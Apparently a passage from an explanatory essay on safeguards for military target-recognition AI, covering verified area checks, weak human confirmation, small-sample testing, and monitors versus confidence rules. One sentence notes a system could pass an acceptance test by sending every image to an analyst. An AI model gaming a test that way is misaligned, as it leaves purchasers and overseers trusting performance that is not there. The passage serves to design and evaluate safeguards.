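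Engineers have to build the limit on severity into the system, because later errors can be worse than any seen in trials. They can formally verify software that checks whether the target's coordinates lie inside an approved area, since the check involves only a few numbers. The person who confirms the target is a weaker safeguard, particularly if the screen shows 90% confidence in a wrong answer. The system can still make errors inside the approved area, so the commander has to consider civilians when choosing it.

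Testing the fallback on 59 unfamiliar images without a failure would support the 95% figure with 95% confidence, but only for images like those in the set. The purchaser should also limit how often the system withholds an answer on images within its domain, because otherwise it could pass by sending every image to an analyst.

Checking the sensor and the angle is easier, because the aircraft already has both readings. Ordinary software could have rejected the overhead images in the Air Force's test without analysing them. A rule based on the program's own confidence would have let most of its wrong answers through. A new type of camouflage changes neither the sensor nor the angle, so detecting it depends on the monitor and on what the red team thought to try.
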